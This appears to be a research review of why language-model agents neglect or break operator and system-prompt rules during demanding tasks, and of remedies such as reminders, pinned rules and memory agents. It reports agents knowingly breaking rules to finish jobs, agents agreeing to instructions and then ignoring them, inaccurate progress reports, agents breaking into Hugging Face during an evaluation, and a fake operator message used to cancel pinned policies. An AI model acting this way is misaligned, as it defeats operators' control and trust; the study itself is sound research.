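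In Control Illusion, Geng and colleagues made a similar comparison, and their results were also uneven. They rewrote their short prompts as long, detailed ones, expanding both the rules and the task. GPT-4o followed the system message's rule in 47% of conflicts with the short prompts and 36% with the long ones, while the rate for the Claude model they tested rose from 20% to 41%. The average over the six models rose only from 24% to 26%. Part of GPT-4o's drop may be unrelated to conflict, because its adherence to a single rule also fell by 5 points.

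Laddha and colleagues varied load more directly, by putting between 2 and 12 instructions in the operator's message. The number of instructions had no consistent effect across the three families. But the experiment used only ten sets of instructions, and the score recorded whether a model followed either side of a conflict, not which side it followed.

### Examples that contradict a rule

An agent's system prompt can also conflict with examples that nobody wrote as instructions. If the refund agent reads old tickets to learn how the company treats late credits, some may show a colleague refunding $140 without asking anyone, which the system prompt forbids.

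*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested how much influence a single bad example has. The models had to infer a hidden rule from a few examples, such as which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for, and apply it to a new case. The researchers then changed one example to follow a different rule. In four models with up to 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. It still fell when only one of eight examples was wrong.

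When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the wrong answer followed the bad example's rule 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B, so confusion alone doesn't explain these errors. How much harm the bad example did also depended on its position in the list, although every example carried the same amount of information.

This experiment had no written rule, so the examples contradicted only one another. If there were a written limit, the agent might more easily dismiss a contrary ticket as a mistake, or it might take the ticket as evidence of how the company applies the limit in practice. An experimenter could test this by keeping the limit in the system prompt and supplying 16 old tickets, of which none, one, four or all 16 break the limit. The prompt's length would stay about the same while the number of contrary examples changed. The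 result would also help explain long sessions like those in Gamage's experiment, where a model's own earlier slips may have acted as examples.

### Signs of the outcome inside the model

When a model ignores its system prompt, the instruction may have had no effect on its internal processing, or it may have had an effect but been overridden. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases. They tested eight models on 41 pairs of contradictory rules, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. Without a conflict, every model followed the rules at least 94% of the time. When the rules conflicted, the models followed the system message in 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96% of replies.

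As a control, the researchers put both rules in one user message and recorded how often the first one won. Compared with that rate, Gemma-4-31B followed the system message 45 points more often, gpt-oss-20b 20 points more often, and Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less often. Balp-Straffon and colleagues class models like Llama as "anti-hierarchy", but the WhoWins results suggest a simpler explanation. In WhoWins, splitting two instructions across two messages lowered the first one's share by 20 to 61 points, even though neither was in a system message. Llama may therefore be responding to the boundary between messages rather than disfavoring the system role.

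Balp-Straffon and colleagues then recorded Llama's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything, and trained a simple classifier to predict which of the conflicting rules it would follow. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which weights both outcomes equally, was 97%. Guessing would give 50%, but a fairer comparison is a classifier given only which rules are in conflict, how they are worded and which one is in the system message. That classifier reached 80%, because Llama nearly always follows certain rules. The activity therefore contains information about the outcome that these features of the prompt do not. Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b gave similar results.

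A classifier can pick up a pattern that doesn't affect the model's choice, so the researchers also pushed Llama's activity at one layer in the direction associated with following the system message. They did this on four of the conflicts. Among coherent replies, the share that followed the system message rose from 13% to 53%, though it barely changed in two of the eight versions of these conflicts. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the share to only 16%.

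So a model that nearly always sides with the user can still be steered towards the system's instruction, which means the instruction is still present in its processing. Jiao and colleagues found something similar with contradictory examples. Both the right rule and the wrong one were detectable in the models' early and middle layers, and the models settled on an answer only in the late layers. Switching off a few attention heads that responded strongly to the bad example improved accuracy by more than 10%.

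Neither study made the task harder while measuring this activity. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used single requests with short tasks. Their method could show whether a demanding task shifts the outcome before the model starts to write. It might also help distinguish a refund agent that never considers its limit from one that considers it and pays anyway, when the prompt contains no contrary instruction.

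## Studies of agents at work

Most of the laboratory tests are short and use rules that serve no purpose outside the test, such as a ban on commas. Studies of agents with real users or realistic jobs find some of the same declines. In those studies, it is harder to tell whether a decline is due to the length of a session or its difficulty, and whether the agent neglected an instruction or knowingly broke it.

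### A career agent checked against its prompts

In a 2025 randomised trial, young adults reflected on their careers in four daily activities, either by filling in a survey form or by talking to a GPT-4o agent. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, compared the agent's replies with its system prompts. The agent and 185 participants produced 17,930 turns of conversation. The trial team rewrote the prompt between a first study with students and a second with a larger online sample, so the same model worked under two sets of instructions. Two newer language models labelled every turn after being tested against human coders.

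| Rule | Prompt | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | 72% of replies complied |
| Close each activity with the scripted ending | Both | 97–98% of sessions complied |
| Ask one question at a time | First | 39% of turns asked for two or more answers |
| Get at least 15 responses from the user | First | 7% of sessions complied |
| Don't be overly agreeable | Second | 51.7% of turns contained praise or reassurance |
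| Ask gently challenging questions | Second | 1.2% of turns contained a challenge |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed none of the rules about manner, and only rules that someone could check by counting. They acknowledge that it broke some of those too. The praise figure includes openers as brief as "Great", and drops to about a third of turns without them. But the agent praised people about half the time whether they were exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words, which is close to the automatic approval the prompt prohibited.

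The task probably didn't displace the instruction to challenge people. The rate of challenges was 1.1% under the first prompt, which never asked for them, so the instruction seems never to have had an effect. Nothing suggests that the agent would have followed it in an easier conversation.

The evidence of a decline is stronger for the length limit. Early in a session, 82% of replies kept to the two-sentence limit, but after the fifteenth turn 62% did. The agent exceeded the limit most in the third activity, where it had to get three concrete steps from each participant, with four details for each step. It often asked for several of these details in one message, along with a commitment.

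This fits the idea that a heavier task displaces a rule, but the evidence is observational. The trial randomly assigned people to the agent or the form, and the form has no system prompt, so that comparison can't test the idea. Nobody assigned participants to long or short sessions, so those who reached a sixteenth turn may have differed from the rest, for example by being less decided. Everyone also did the activities in the same order. Comparing the two prompts doesn't remove these differences, because each prompt was used with different participants. An agent that must collect twelve details in two-sentence replies also has conflicting instructions, so some of the drift may come from that conflict.

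### One comment in 1,650 coding sessions

Many software projects contain a configuration file that a coding agent reads at the start of each session, and the project's owners use it much as an operator uses a system prompt. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) put a rule in such a file requiring Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". A program checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions. In sessions without a configuration file, none of the functions had the comment.

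McMillan varied four features of the file. This table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position of the rule | Five places, from top to bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 |

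None of these differences is statistically significant. A further analysis favoured no effect over an effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. For position and number of files, the data rule out only effects larger than about 6 points. The padding imitated the guidance in real configuration files, so the longer files presumably held more instructions as well as more text. The length result is therefore weak evidence against the rule-count hypothesis, though 500 lines is only about ten pages.

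Adherence depended much more on the coding task than on the file. It was 83% and 84% on two small jobs that needed about one function each, and 73% on a login system and 71% on an analytics page that needed about 15 functions each. McMillan rates the analytics page as more complex than the login system, so complexity made almost no difference when the amount of code was similar. But the ratings are his own, and nobody checked them against how often the agent succeeded.

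The lowest figure, 45%, came from the only task that was mainly about changing existing code. This may be because writing the first line of a new function is a cue for the comment, while an agent editing the middle of an old function may never touch its first line. McMillan warns against generalising from one task.

Adherence also fell as a session went on. On average, each further function lowered the odds of a comment by 5.6%. If an agent starts with an 80% chance of adding the comment, this brings the chance down to about 64% by the fifteenth function:

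odds of 4 to 1 × 0.944¹⁴ ≈ 1.8 to 1

The results varied widely between tasks. The odds fell by 17% per function on the analytics page and by 4.5% in the job on existing code, but showed no steady trend in the login system. On the analytics page, the comment appeared in 98% of the first three functions when they belonged to components (reusable parts of a page), but in only 14% of the sixteenth to twenty-third. Adherence stayed high throughout in files that define whole pages and layouts, so the later functions were partly of a different kind.

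McMillan noticed this decline while examining the data and had not planned to test for it. It also starts early, with the first omission typically at the fourth function in sessions that had any. Once a function without the comment is in the context, the agent may copy it, as Gamage's models may have copied their own bullet points. Gamage's suggested test, correcting the earlier output, would work here too.

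Claude Opus 4.6 added the comment 55% of the time, compared with 68% for Sonnet 4.6 with the same file. Opus 4.7 added it 82% of the time when it wrote any code, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code that turns on extra thinking by default, so the higher rate may not be due to the model alone.

### Reporting progress midway and at the end

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) added a standing rule to τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation in which an agent uses tools to solve a customer's problem. The agent had to end every message to the customer with a tag naming the stage of the job: gathering information, ready to act, partway through or finished.

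Eleven models completed the full set of telephone-company problems. Seven added a tag at least 93% of the time, and the other four at most 10% of the time. GPT-5.5 named the right stage 99% of the time before its first action, 12% of the time midway and 87% of the time after finishing the job. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. Both models nearly always included a tag, so they were reporting inaccurately rather than neglecting the rule to report. The wrong tags usually named a stage that was already over.

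Newer models had trouble at the other end of the job. GPT-6 Astra was right 100% of the time midway but 48% of the time after completion, and Claude Opus 5 scored 95% and 64%. (GPT-6 Astra wrapped its messages in a data format that the strict scoring rejected, so its figures come from scoring that ignores the wrapper.)

Wang and colleagues then built StageIF, which stops twelve scripted jobs at fixed points and checks whether the model gives the right report. Here, models often left the report out or called the next tool instead, which is closer to neglect. This table shows how often four of the models reported correctly, in per cent:

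| Model | Waiting for the user | Ready to act | One step done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 75.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 62.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7 | 58.2 | 34.5 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 97.9 |

Distance from the instruction can't explain this pattern, because the instruction is farthest away when the job is finished. The effort of working out the stage doesn't explain it either. When Wang and colleagues stated the correct stage in the context, the gap between unfinished and finished jobs shrank by at most about a sixth in the six models with a clear gap. This result is hard to reconcile with the shared-capacity hypothesis, at least if judging the stage uses up the capacity.

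In the middle of a job, unlike at the end, the model has other work to do. In a comparison of three duties, models added a completion mark to their final reply 99% of the time. They gave the stage report in 98% of final replies but only 44% of the time at earlier points. A final reply is a clear cue, and the model has no tool call to make alongside the report. Required endings often failed in Mittal's experiment, but there the model had to fit a second task into the same answer.

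The high scores at the end may also partly reflect a habit of adding a report to any closing message. A model with that habit would score well without checking whether the rule applied. When the user said thanks after a finished job and no report was due, the nine models added one anyway 63% to 100% of the time.

A reminder at the end of the prompt reduced only omissions. At the two middle points, the share of responses without a report fell from 25% to 17%, but the share that called a tool instead stayed at about half, and fully correct responses rose only from 11% to 14%. Turning on thinking changed adherence at the unfinished stages by −12.5 to +7.5 points in four models, compared with gaps of 52 to 88 points. In one of these models, thinking reduced omissions from 37% to 21% but raised tool calls in place of reports from 21% to 40%.

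### Coding requirements that accumulate

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, asked coding agents to build the server for a blogging website. They kept the required behaviour the same and added up to three structural requirements: a layered architecture, a particular database and a particular library for querying it. Across eight capable combinations of model and agent software, the share of tests passed was on average 30 percentage points lower with all three requirements than with none.

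Most of those tests check whether the website works, so the large drop may not mean that adherence fell as rules were added. Any server that broke a structural requirement scored zero, but the average drop was still 28 points without this penalty. A judge model attributed only two of 194 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next mainly to a broken requirement. Neither figure counts every violation, because a zero barely changes the score of a server that hardly works, and each failed run received only one label. Still, the agents seem to have mostly followed the requirements and written worse software as a result.

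The number of requirements also mattered less than their content. Specifying the PostgreSQL database lowered the score by 19 points and the layered architecture by 9, while specifying the query library lowered it by about one. A requirement does more harm when it creates more work. Qi and colleagues found a similar drop in performance when they added rules to problems a model had already solved.

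Real projects rarely seem to start breaking structural rules they once followed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may depend on which, all taken from files written for coding agents. It found that 129 held throughout, 51 were already broken when they were written, and only four were broken later. The automatic checker missed violations in 5 of a sample of 40 rules it passed, so the count of 129 is somewhat too high. Where existing code already breaks a rule, an agent has contrary examples from the start.

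Some rules, such as running the tests before reporting success, govern how an agent works rather than what it writes. *ZORO* (2026) found that coding agents without added enforcement followed 35% of these process rules and 59% of rules about the code itself. It suggests that agents can pick up the code rules from patterns in existing files, which don't show the order in which someone ran the tests.

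### Service agents on harder jobs

Several benchmarks test service and office agents under company policies, but they seldom vary task difficulty while keeping the policy fixed. *Anchor* (2026) comes closest to doing this. It generated easy, medium and hard tasks in business-planning software and gave coding agents five attempts at each. The agents solved 70.5% of the easy tasks and 22.3% of the hard ones at least once, and most failures came from violating explicit constraints. But these constraints are part of the problem to solve, like the requirement that a timetable contain no clashes, so violating one is closer to getting the task wrong than to neglecting a system-prompt instruction.

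*MANTRA* (2026) offers indirect evidence that difficulty can matter more than length. Six models did worse in the customer-service settings with shorter manuals and fewer tools. The paper attributes this to the tools being more complex, but the settings also differ in other ways. Of all the failed checks, 76% involved a missing tool call that was required either on its own or before or after another step. An agent that pays a refund without requesting approval makes the same kind of mistake.

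Agents seem much less likely to neglect prohibitions than other instructions. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents avoided every forbidden action in 91.2% of 2,640 trials that had a policy restriction, but completed the whole job correctly in only 66.8%. The 91.2% may include trials in which the agent gave up early.

Realistic policy documents are harder still for agents to follow. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) gave agents company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, and the best agent passed 36.2% of trials. Some agents followed a nearby request instead of the policy, skipped checks or lost track of details during the job. If an agent must meet all of the roughly 13 criteria for each company to pass, one that met each criterion 92% of the time would score about the same.

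### Breaking a rule to finish

An agent that skips a required approval may have lost track of it, or may have decided that finishing was more important. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied the second possibility with 97 office scenarios in which the agent could not both finish the job and follow a rule. In one scenario, a research payment needed two signatures but had only one. The rule appeared either in an internal document or in the user's request, and nobody was available to approve an exception.

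Lee and colleagues tested twelve open-weight models, which broke a rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in a document and 4.7% when the user stated it. They then told the agents to finish the task and sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early. With the same task and rule, violations rose to 43.6% when the rule was in the document and 8.5% when the user stated it. The longer runs can't explain all of the increase, because half of the agents that broke a rule only under this pressure did so before they were sent back.

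In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the agent had been shown the rule before it first used a work tool. Lee and colleagues also had a judge model read a sample of runs in which the agent broke the rule only under pressure. In 87 of the 98 cases where the rule was in a document, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Agents usually cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule. In the payment scenario, Gemma 4 12B noted that an alternative payment route was only for payments that a bank had returned, and then used it anyway.

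A knowing breach is easier to identify in this study than in the others because the agent's reasoning is written down. McMillan's study gives the clearest evidence of neglect, because an agent gains almost nothing by deliberately leaving out a comment. In 112 sessions the agent acknowledged the rule, yet 28% of the functions it wrote in those sessions lacked the comment. The career agent's transcripts don't show whether it neglected its rules or knowingly broke them, because they contain neither reasoning nor questions about the rules. The missing progress reports are ambiguous too, because making a tool call instead of reporting moves the job forward, which gives the agent a reason to skip the report.

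An agent can agree to follow a rule and then break it. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) had users tell agents to open each file individually. In all ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then processed the files in bulk. Its agreement shows that it had noticed the instruction, but it may still have neglected it afterwards. Across Shin's tests, removing the tools for delegating the work raised compliance from 0% to 75%. Part of that rise is unavoidable, since an agent without those tools has little choice but to open the files.

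An incident at OpenAI suggests that a hard task can make an agent more likely to break rules because the permitted methods fail, even when the task does not overload the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's technical report, the agents had been trained to be persistent, rarely gave up, and increasingly turned to forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve.

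An experimenter could test for this in the refund example by keeping the calculation equally hard and varying only whether a manager is available. If the agent exceeds its limit only when nobody can approve the refund, it is probably doing so to finish the job, and a simpler billing manual wouldn't help.

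## What reminders, restated rules and extra reasoning change

A remedy that works can show what was wrong. Suppose the refund agent has stopped asking for approval, and one sentence at the end of the prompt makes it start again. The billing system is no simpler than before, so its difficulty alone can't have been the obstacle. Step by step, the argument is:

1. If a demanding task leaves an agent too little capacity to apply a rule, the agent will keep breaking the rule until the task gets easier or the capacity grows.
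2. A reminder changes neither. It adds a few words and leaves the task as hard as it was.
3. With the reminder, the agent obeys the rule.
4. So the agent had enough capacity all along, and probably lacked something to bring the rule to mind.

The main objection is to step 1. A reminder might make the agent use more of a limited capacity on the rule and less on the task. Adherence would then rise while task performance fell, which is consistent with the shared-capacity hypothesis. When Qi and colleagues controlled for prompt length, adding rules did lower six models' performance by 3 to 8 points on problems the models had already solved.

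An experimenter can answer the objection by measuring how well the agent does the task as well as how often it follows the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reminder raises requests for approval from 85% to 97%. If the agent calculates the refund correctly in 90% of conversations with or without the reminder, the reminder hasn't made it worse at the task. A drop to 78% with the reminder would probably mean that the agent was paying more attention to the rule and less to the calculation.

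Step 4 also doesn't fully follow from step 3. A reminder at the end of a prompt repeats the rule, but it also puts the rule closer to the answer and makes it seem important. If the reminder works, that is stronger evidence that the agent had capacity to spare than that it was missing a cue. The test should also include $40 refunds, which don't need approval, to check whether the reminder just makes the agent ask for approval every time.

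### Reminders at the end of the prompt

Mittal stated the rule under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended the prompt by telling the model to remember it. Adherence ranged from 90% to 100% across all combinations of model and added task, compared with 67% to 88% without the reminder.

Those figures can't support the argument, because the prompts with reminders also left out the original piece of writing. The average response to a prompt with one problem shrank from 624 tokens to 317. Adherence was even higher than with the piece of writing alone, which suggests the new prompts were easier.

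Mittal's smaller test, which listed up to five rules separately, is a fairer comparison because only the closing sentence changed. With the reminder, the share of answers that obeyed every rule rose from 77.0% to 82.8% for o4-mini, from 77.5% to 79.2% for DeepSeek and from 91.7% to 94.2% for Llama. Each figure comes from about 120 prompts, so chance could explain all three gains. In individual conditions of about ten prompts each, DeepSeek's score rose or fell by as much as 30 points with the reminder.

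The paper's table of task scores covers only the prompts with reminders, so we can't tell from it whether the reminder itself lowered scores. Compared with prompts that had neither a rule nor a reminder, trivia scores changed by less than a point and multiple-choice scores fell by 6 to 10 points. Some of that fall may come from the scoring method. When the scoring program found no standard phrase giving the answer, it looked for a capital letter from A to D, and a rule about capitals could cause errors in that step.

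Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *MMMT-IF*, though the models they tested are now old. They took 71 conversations about images and inserted up to six rules between the questions, such as "Start every sentence with the letter (S)". Each rule applied to all later answers. They then repeated every rule at the end of the context and left the originals in place. Adherence rose by about 22 points on average. It rose from 47% to 74% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 77% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

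The questions were the same and the prompt was slightly longer, so neither an easier task nor a shorter context explains the gain. But the list at the end also gathered rules that had been scattered over many turns, so the result fits both the presentation hypothesis and the missing-cue hypothesis. The score also doesn't measure whether the answer was right, so it doesn't settle the main objection. Nor did repetition make the models dependable, since all four attempts at an answer obeyed every rule in only 43% of cases, up from 16%.

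A reminder at the end doesn't always help this much. It barely improved the progress reports that Wang, Wang and Wu asked for in the middle of a job.

Gamage says in the abstract that restating rules during a long session restores compliance, but did not restate them in any of the trials. The paper recommends restating them at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3, based on when adherence to the ban on bullet points fell to 50%. An operator would want to restate the rules well before half the reports break one. The interval for Qwen also fits only the sessions without extra tools, since with them Qwen obeyed the ban just 10% of the time at turn 5.

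Restating a rule may well work for a while, since adherence in SEQUOR's conversations recovered each time the user replaced an old rule with a new one. Gamage's set-up could easily test whether repeating the same rule also restores adherence when the context already contains answers that break it.

### Asking in advance

A reminder can also come long before the agent needs it. Zhang and colleagues added a request such as "give me a heads-up if I forget" to the user's original remark and changed nothing else. The request was as far from the trigger as the remark, so nearness can't explain any gain. It also didn't hint at what the trigger would be.

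This table shows how often GPT-4.1 then gave the reminder, in per cent. An overloaded trigger is one that comes with another request:

| Constraint | Clean trigger, no request in advance | Overloaded trigger, no request in advance | Clean trigger, with request | Overloaded trigger, with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced objects | 57.4 | 25.0 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Deadlines | 58.7 | 35.0 | 81.1 | 51.0 |
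| Household rules | 96.2 | 64.7 | 99.2 | 87.2 |
| Interrupted work | 96.4 | 23.2 | 98.2 | 73.2 |

For misplaced objects, the rate at which GPT-4.1 gave a reminder after a clean trigger rose from 57% to 100%. The rate of unnecessary reminders, given when the problem had gone away, rose much less, from 18% to 27%, so GPT-4.1 had mostly become better at noticing when a reminder was due.

The advance request raised every adherence rate in the table, but it didn't always make the model less sensitive to the second task. For interrupted work, the drop caused by overloading shrank from 73 points to 25. For misplaced objects, it grew from 32 points to 40, partly because the request had raised the starting rate to 100%, which left more room for a drop.

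The request is also an odd cue, since nothing new happens when the agent has to act. It seems to work by turning a passing remark into an instruction. A refund limit in a system prompt is already an instruction, so an operator has less to gain by adding "remember to apply this".

Keeping the information permanently in the system prompt has a more mixed effect. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a memory system that copied important facts there. Reminders after overloaded triggers rose from 37% to 54%, but the share of cases where the model correctly stayed silent fell from 77% to 55%. Three systems that searched the history for relevant passages did worse than using the plain conversation alone. Such searches need some resemblance between the trigger and the constraint, which is missing when, for example, the trigger is "I've arrived" and the constraint is in a remark about a cello.

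### Rules that the software puts back

Chen tested pinning as a remedy for compaction. The software keeps a copy of the rule outside the history and inserts it word for word after each summary. The pinned text was about 47 tokens long and cut violations from 30% to zero across all seven models.

Chen also checked whether pinning a rule makes models refuse allowed actions that look like forbidden ones, as the main objection predicts. Three models received requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something under the spending limit. They completed 99% of these requests with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it was in its original place in an uncompressed history, so pinning evidently didn't cause such refusals.

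In a smaller test with three models, another defence, marking outside content in the prompt as untrusted data, did not reduce violations after compaction. The violation rate was 43% with the label and 40% with no defence. The label can help a model resist an instruction it shouldn't follow, but it can't restore one that the summary has deleted. The result therefore helps to confirm that deleted instructions caused the violations.

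The pinning results are only weak evidence on whether load displaces instructions, however, because the models never broke a rule that they could still see. Pinning still worked when Chen pinned the rule among 15 others, but violations rose from zero to 17% when the recent conversation included a fake operator message cancelling the pinned policies. Labelling the pinned rules as impossible to override reduced violations only to 10%.

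### A second model that decides when to speak

A fixed reminder appears whether or not the agent needs it. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a more selective system at Meta, in which a second model, the memory agent, monitors the working agent. At every step, the memory agent reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own notes, which record requirements, facts and failed attempts. It then updates the notes and either adds a short reminder to the working agent's next prompt or adds nothing.

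In one airline conversation, a customer claimed Gold status, but the company's records showed an ordinary member. Working alone, the agent paid compensation on the customer's word. When paired with the memory agent, it received a reminder to rely on verified records.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 19 more of the 278 customer-service tasks in τ²-bench and seven more of 85 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a computer's command line. Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table gives the percentage of customer-service tasks that Sonnet completed (the full system scored slightly lower here than in the main results):

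| Version | Airline | Retail | Telephone | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory agent | 68.0 | 49.1 | 55.3 | 55.0 |
| Full system | 78.0 | 57.0 | 57.9 | 61.2 |
| All notes shown at every step | 74.0 | 52.6 | 57.9 | 58.6 |
| A reminder at every step | 72.0 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 61.5 |
| Reminders without stored notes | 62.0 | 54.4 | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Mem0, a general memory store | 68.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

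The table gives little support for Wu and colleagues' conclusion that selective reminders work best. A reminder at every step did just as well overall. The full system leads only if the three businesses count equally, and that lead comes from the airline tasks, where it scored 78% against 72%, a difference of three tasks out of 50.

The gains may also come partly from a stronger model's advice rather than from restored memory. Reminders without stored notes worked almost as well as the full system. When Opus 4.6 was both the worker and the memory agent, it completed only seven more customer-service tasks and two more command-line tasks than it did alone.

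The experiment bears on the main objection because it scores completed jobs. If reminders had improved rule-following only by making the rest of the work worse, the number of completed jobs would probably not have risen. But Wu and colleagues didn't score rule-following separately, so the gain could come from remembered facts and failed attempts as much as from remembered rules.

### Thinking before answering

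Researchers disagree about whether reasoning before an answer helps a model follow rules. The best evidence that it does comes from Zhang and colleagues' test of overloaded triggers, where adding a second request cut GPT-5.2's reminder rate by 25 percentage points with no reasoning, 9 with medium reasoning and 7 with high reasoning. Unnecessary reminders were about equally common at every setting, so more reasoning helped the model keep giving the required reminders and didn't just make it give reminders more often.

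This result is ambiguous about the cause. Reasoning gives a model more computation, which might count as extra capacity. But it also lets the model write down what matters before it acts, and that note can then serve as a cue.

By contrast, *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that asking models to reason step by step before answering, a method called chain-of-thought prompting, can make them follow instructions less well. On IFEval, the set of format rules that Mittal also used, adherence fell in 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%. Reasoning helped with rules such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter six times, but it hurt when the model focused on the content and exceeded a word limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule. The paper also found that models attended less to the words of the rule while writing the answer if they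 had reasoned first.

Reasoning that a model learned in training is different from a request to think step by step, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval with its built-in reasoning off and 90.2% with it on. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, but the two models also differ in their training.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) partly reconciles the two sides. It tests five sizes of Qwen3 on IFEval with thinking on and off, keeping the weights and task the same. Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which a model obeyed every rule by only 0.6 to 3.5 points. But between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from success to failure or the reverse, so the small average drop reflects larger gains and losses that mostly cancel out.

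Compliance rose by 5.3 points for rules that need counting or planning across the whole answer, such as a word count, but fell by 8.5 points for rules about exact form, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so some contrast between them was inevitable. Four Hunyuan models showed the same split, which is more convincing because they played no part in defining the groups. Their compliance rose by 11 to 20 points for planning rules and fell by 5 to 10 points for exact-form rules.

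Part of the damage comes from longer answers. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the loss on exact-form rules shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. That comparison discards between 42% and 76% of the pairs, including those where thinking changed the length most, so it can't establish exactly how much of the loss comes from length.

Reasoning about a rule also didn't guarantee that a model would follow it. Senthil Kumar used another model to score how closely the reasoning matched each rule. For planning rules, the match had almost no correlation with success (0.02). It was closest, on average, in the 39 cases where thinking turned a success into a failure. In these cases, the reasoning seems to have covered the rule but the output still broke it, much as people can neglect a rule they can recite.

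The refund limit belongs to neither of Senthil Kumar's groups. It requires the agent to notice a condition before it acts, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues tested, so reasoning is more likely to help than to harm, provided it mentions the limit. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) put up to eight harmless turns between a system instruction and a user's contrary request, and found that models generally disobeyed the system instruction more often as the distance grew. In Gemma-4-31B, which disobeyed fairly rarely, more of the failures came from reasoning that never identified the instruction correctly.

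The effect of extra reasoning also depends on the model. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) gave models a meaning for a word they had to translate, and in one version told them to ignore that meaning. GPT-5.5 still used it in 29% of those trials with reasoning off, and in none with medium reasoning. Two Qwen3 models got worse with thinking on, using the supplied meaning almost every time. An operator can't assume that a setting that helps one model will help another. Laddha and colleagues found the same with conflicting instructions.

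Li and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of reasoning while avoiding the harm. Having models check their drafts against the instructions raised adherence on IFEval in 10 of 13 models, compared with step-by-step reasoning alone. On harder instructions with several linked conditions, the same check often lowered adherence. Using a small classifier to choose when models should reason gave more consistent results, but mostly returned adherence to about its level without reasoning.

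### Training

Mittal recommends that training should reward models for following rules during demanding tasks. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) addresses the tension between reasoning and following strict instructions, which is only part of the problem for an agent doing a demanding task. It improves instruction-following in reasoning models by merging weights rather than retraining, and it preserves the format of their reasoning.

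Wu and colleagues trained the memory agent that gives reminders, rather than the working agent that receives them. An untrained Qwen3.5-27B memory agent slightly lowered the working agent's average score on a set of command-line tasks, from 0.709 to 0.693. After learning from a stronger model's examples, it raised the score to 0.720, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded it when the task succeeded, to 0.734. On Terminal-Bench, which it had not trained on, the working agent completed three more tasks out of 85. The gains are small, but the untrained model's result shows that badly judged reminders can make the working agent perform worse.

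A reward for following instructions during demanding tasks would have to account for both kinds of mistake. If every training conversation contained a refund above $100, an agent could earn full marks by asking for approval each time, and the training would produce the same excess of reminders that GPT-5.2 shows. That strategy would fail if the training also included $40 refunds and scored whether the agent calculated each amount correctly.
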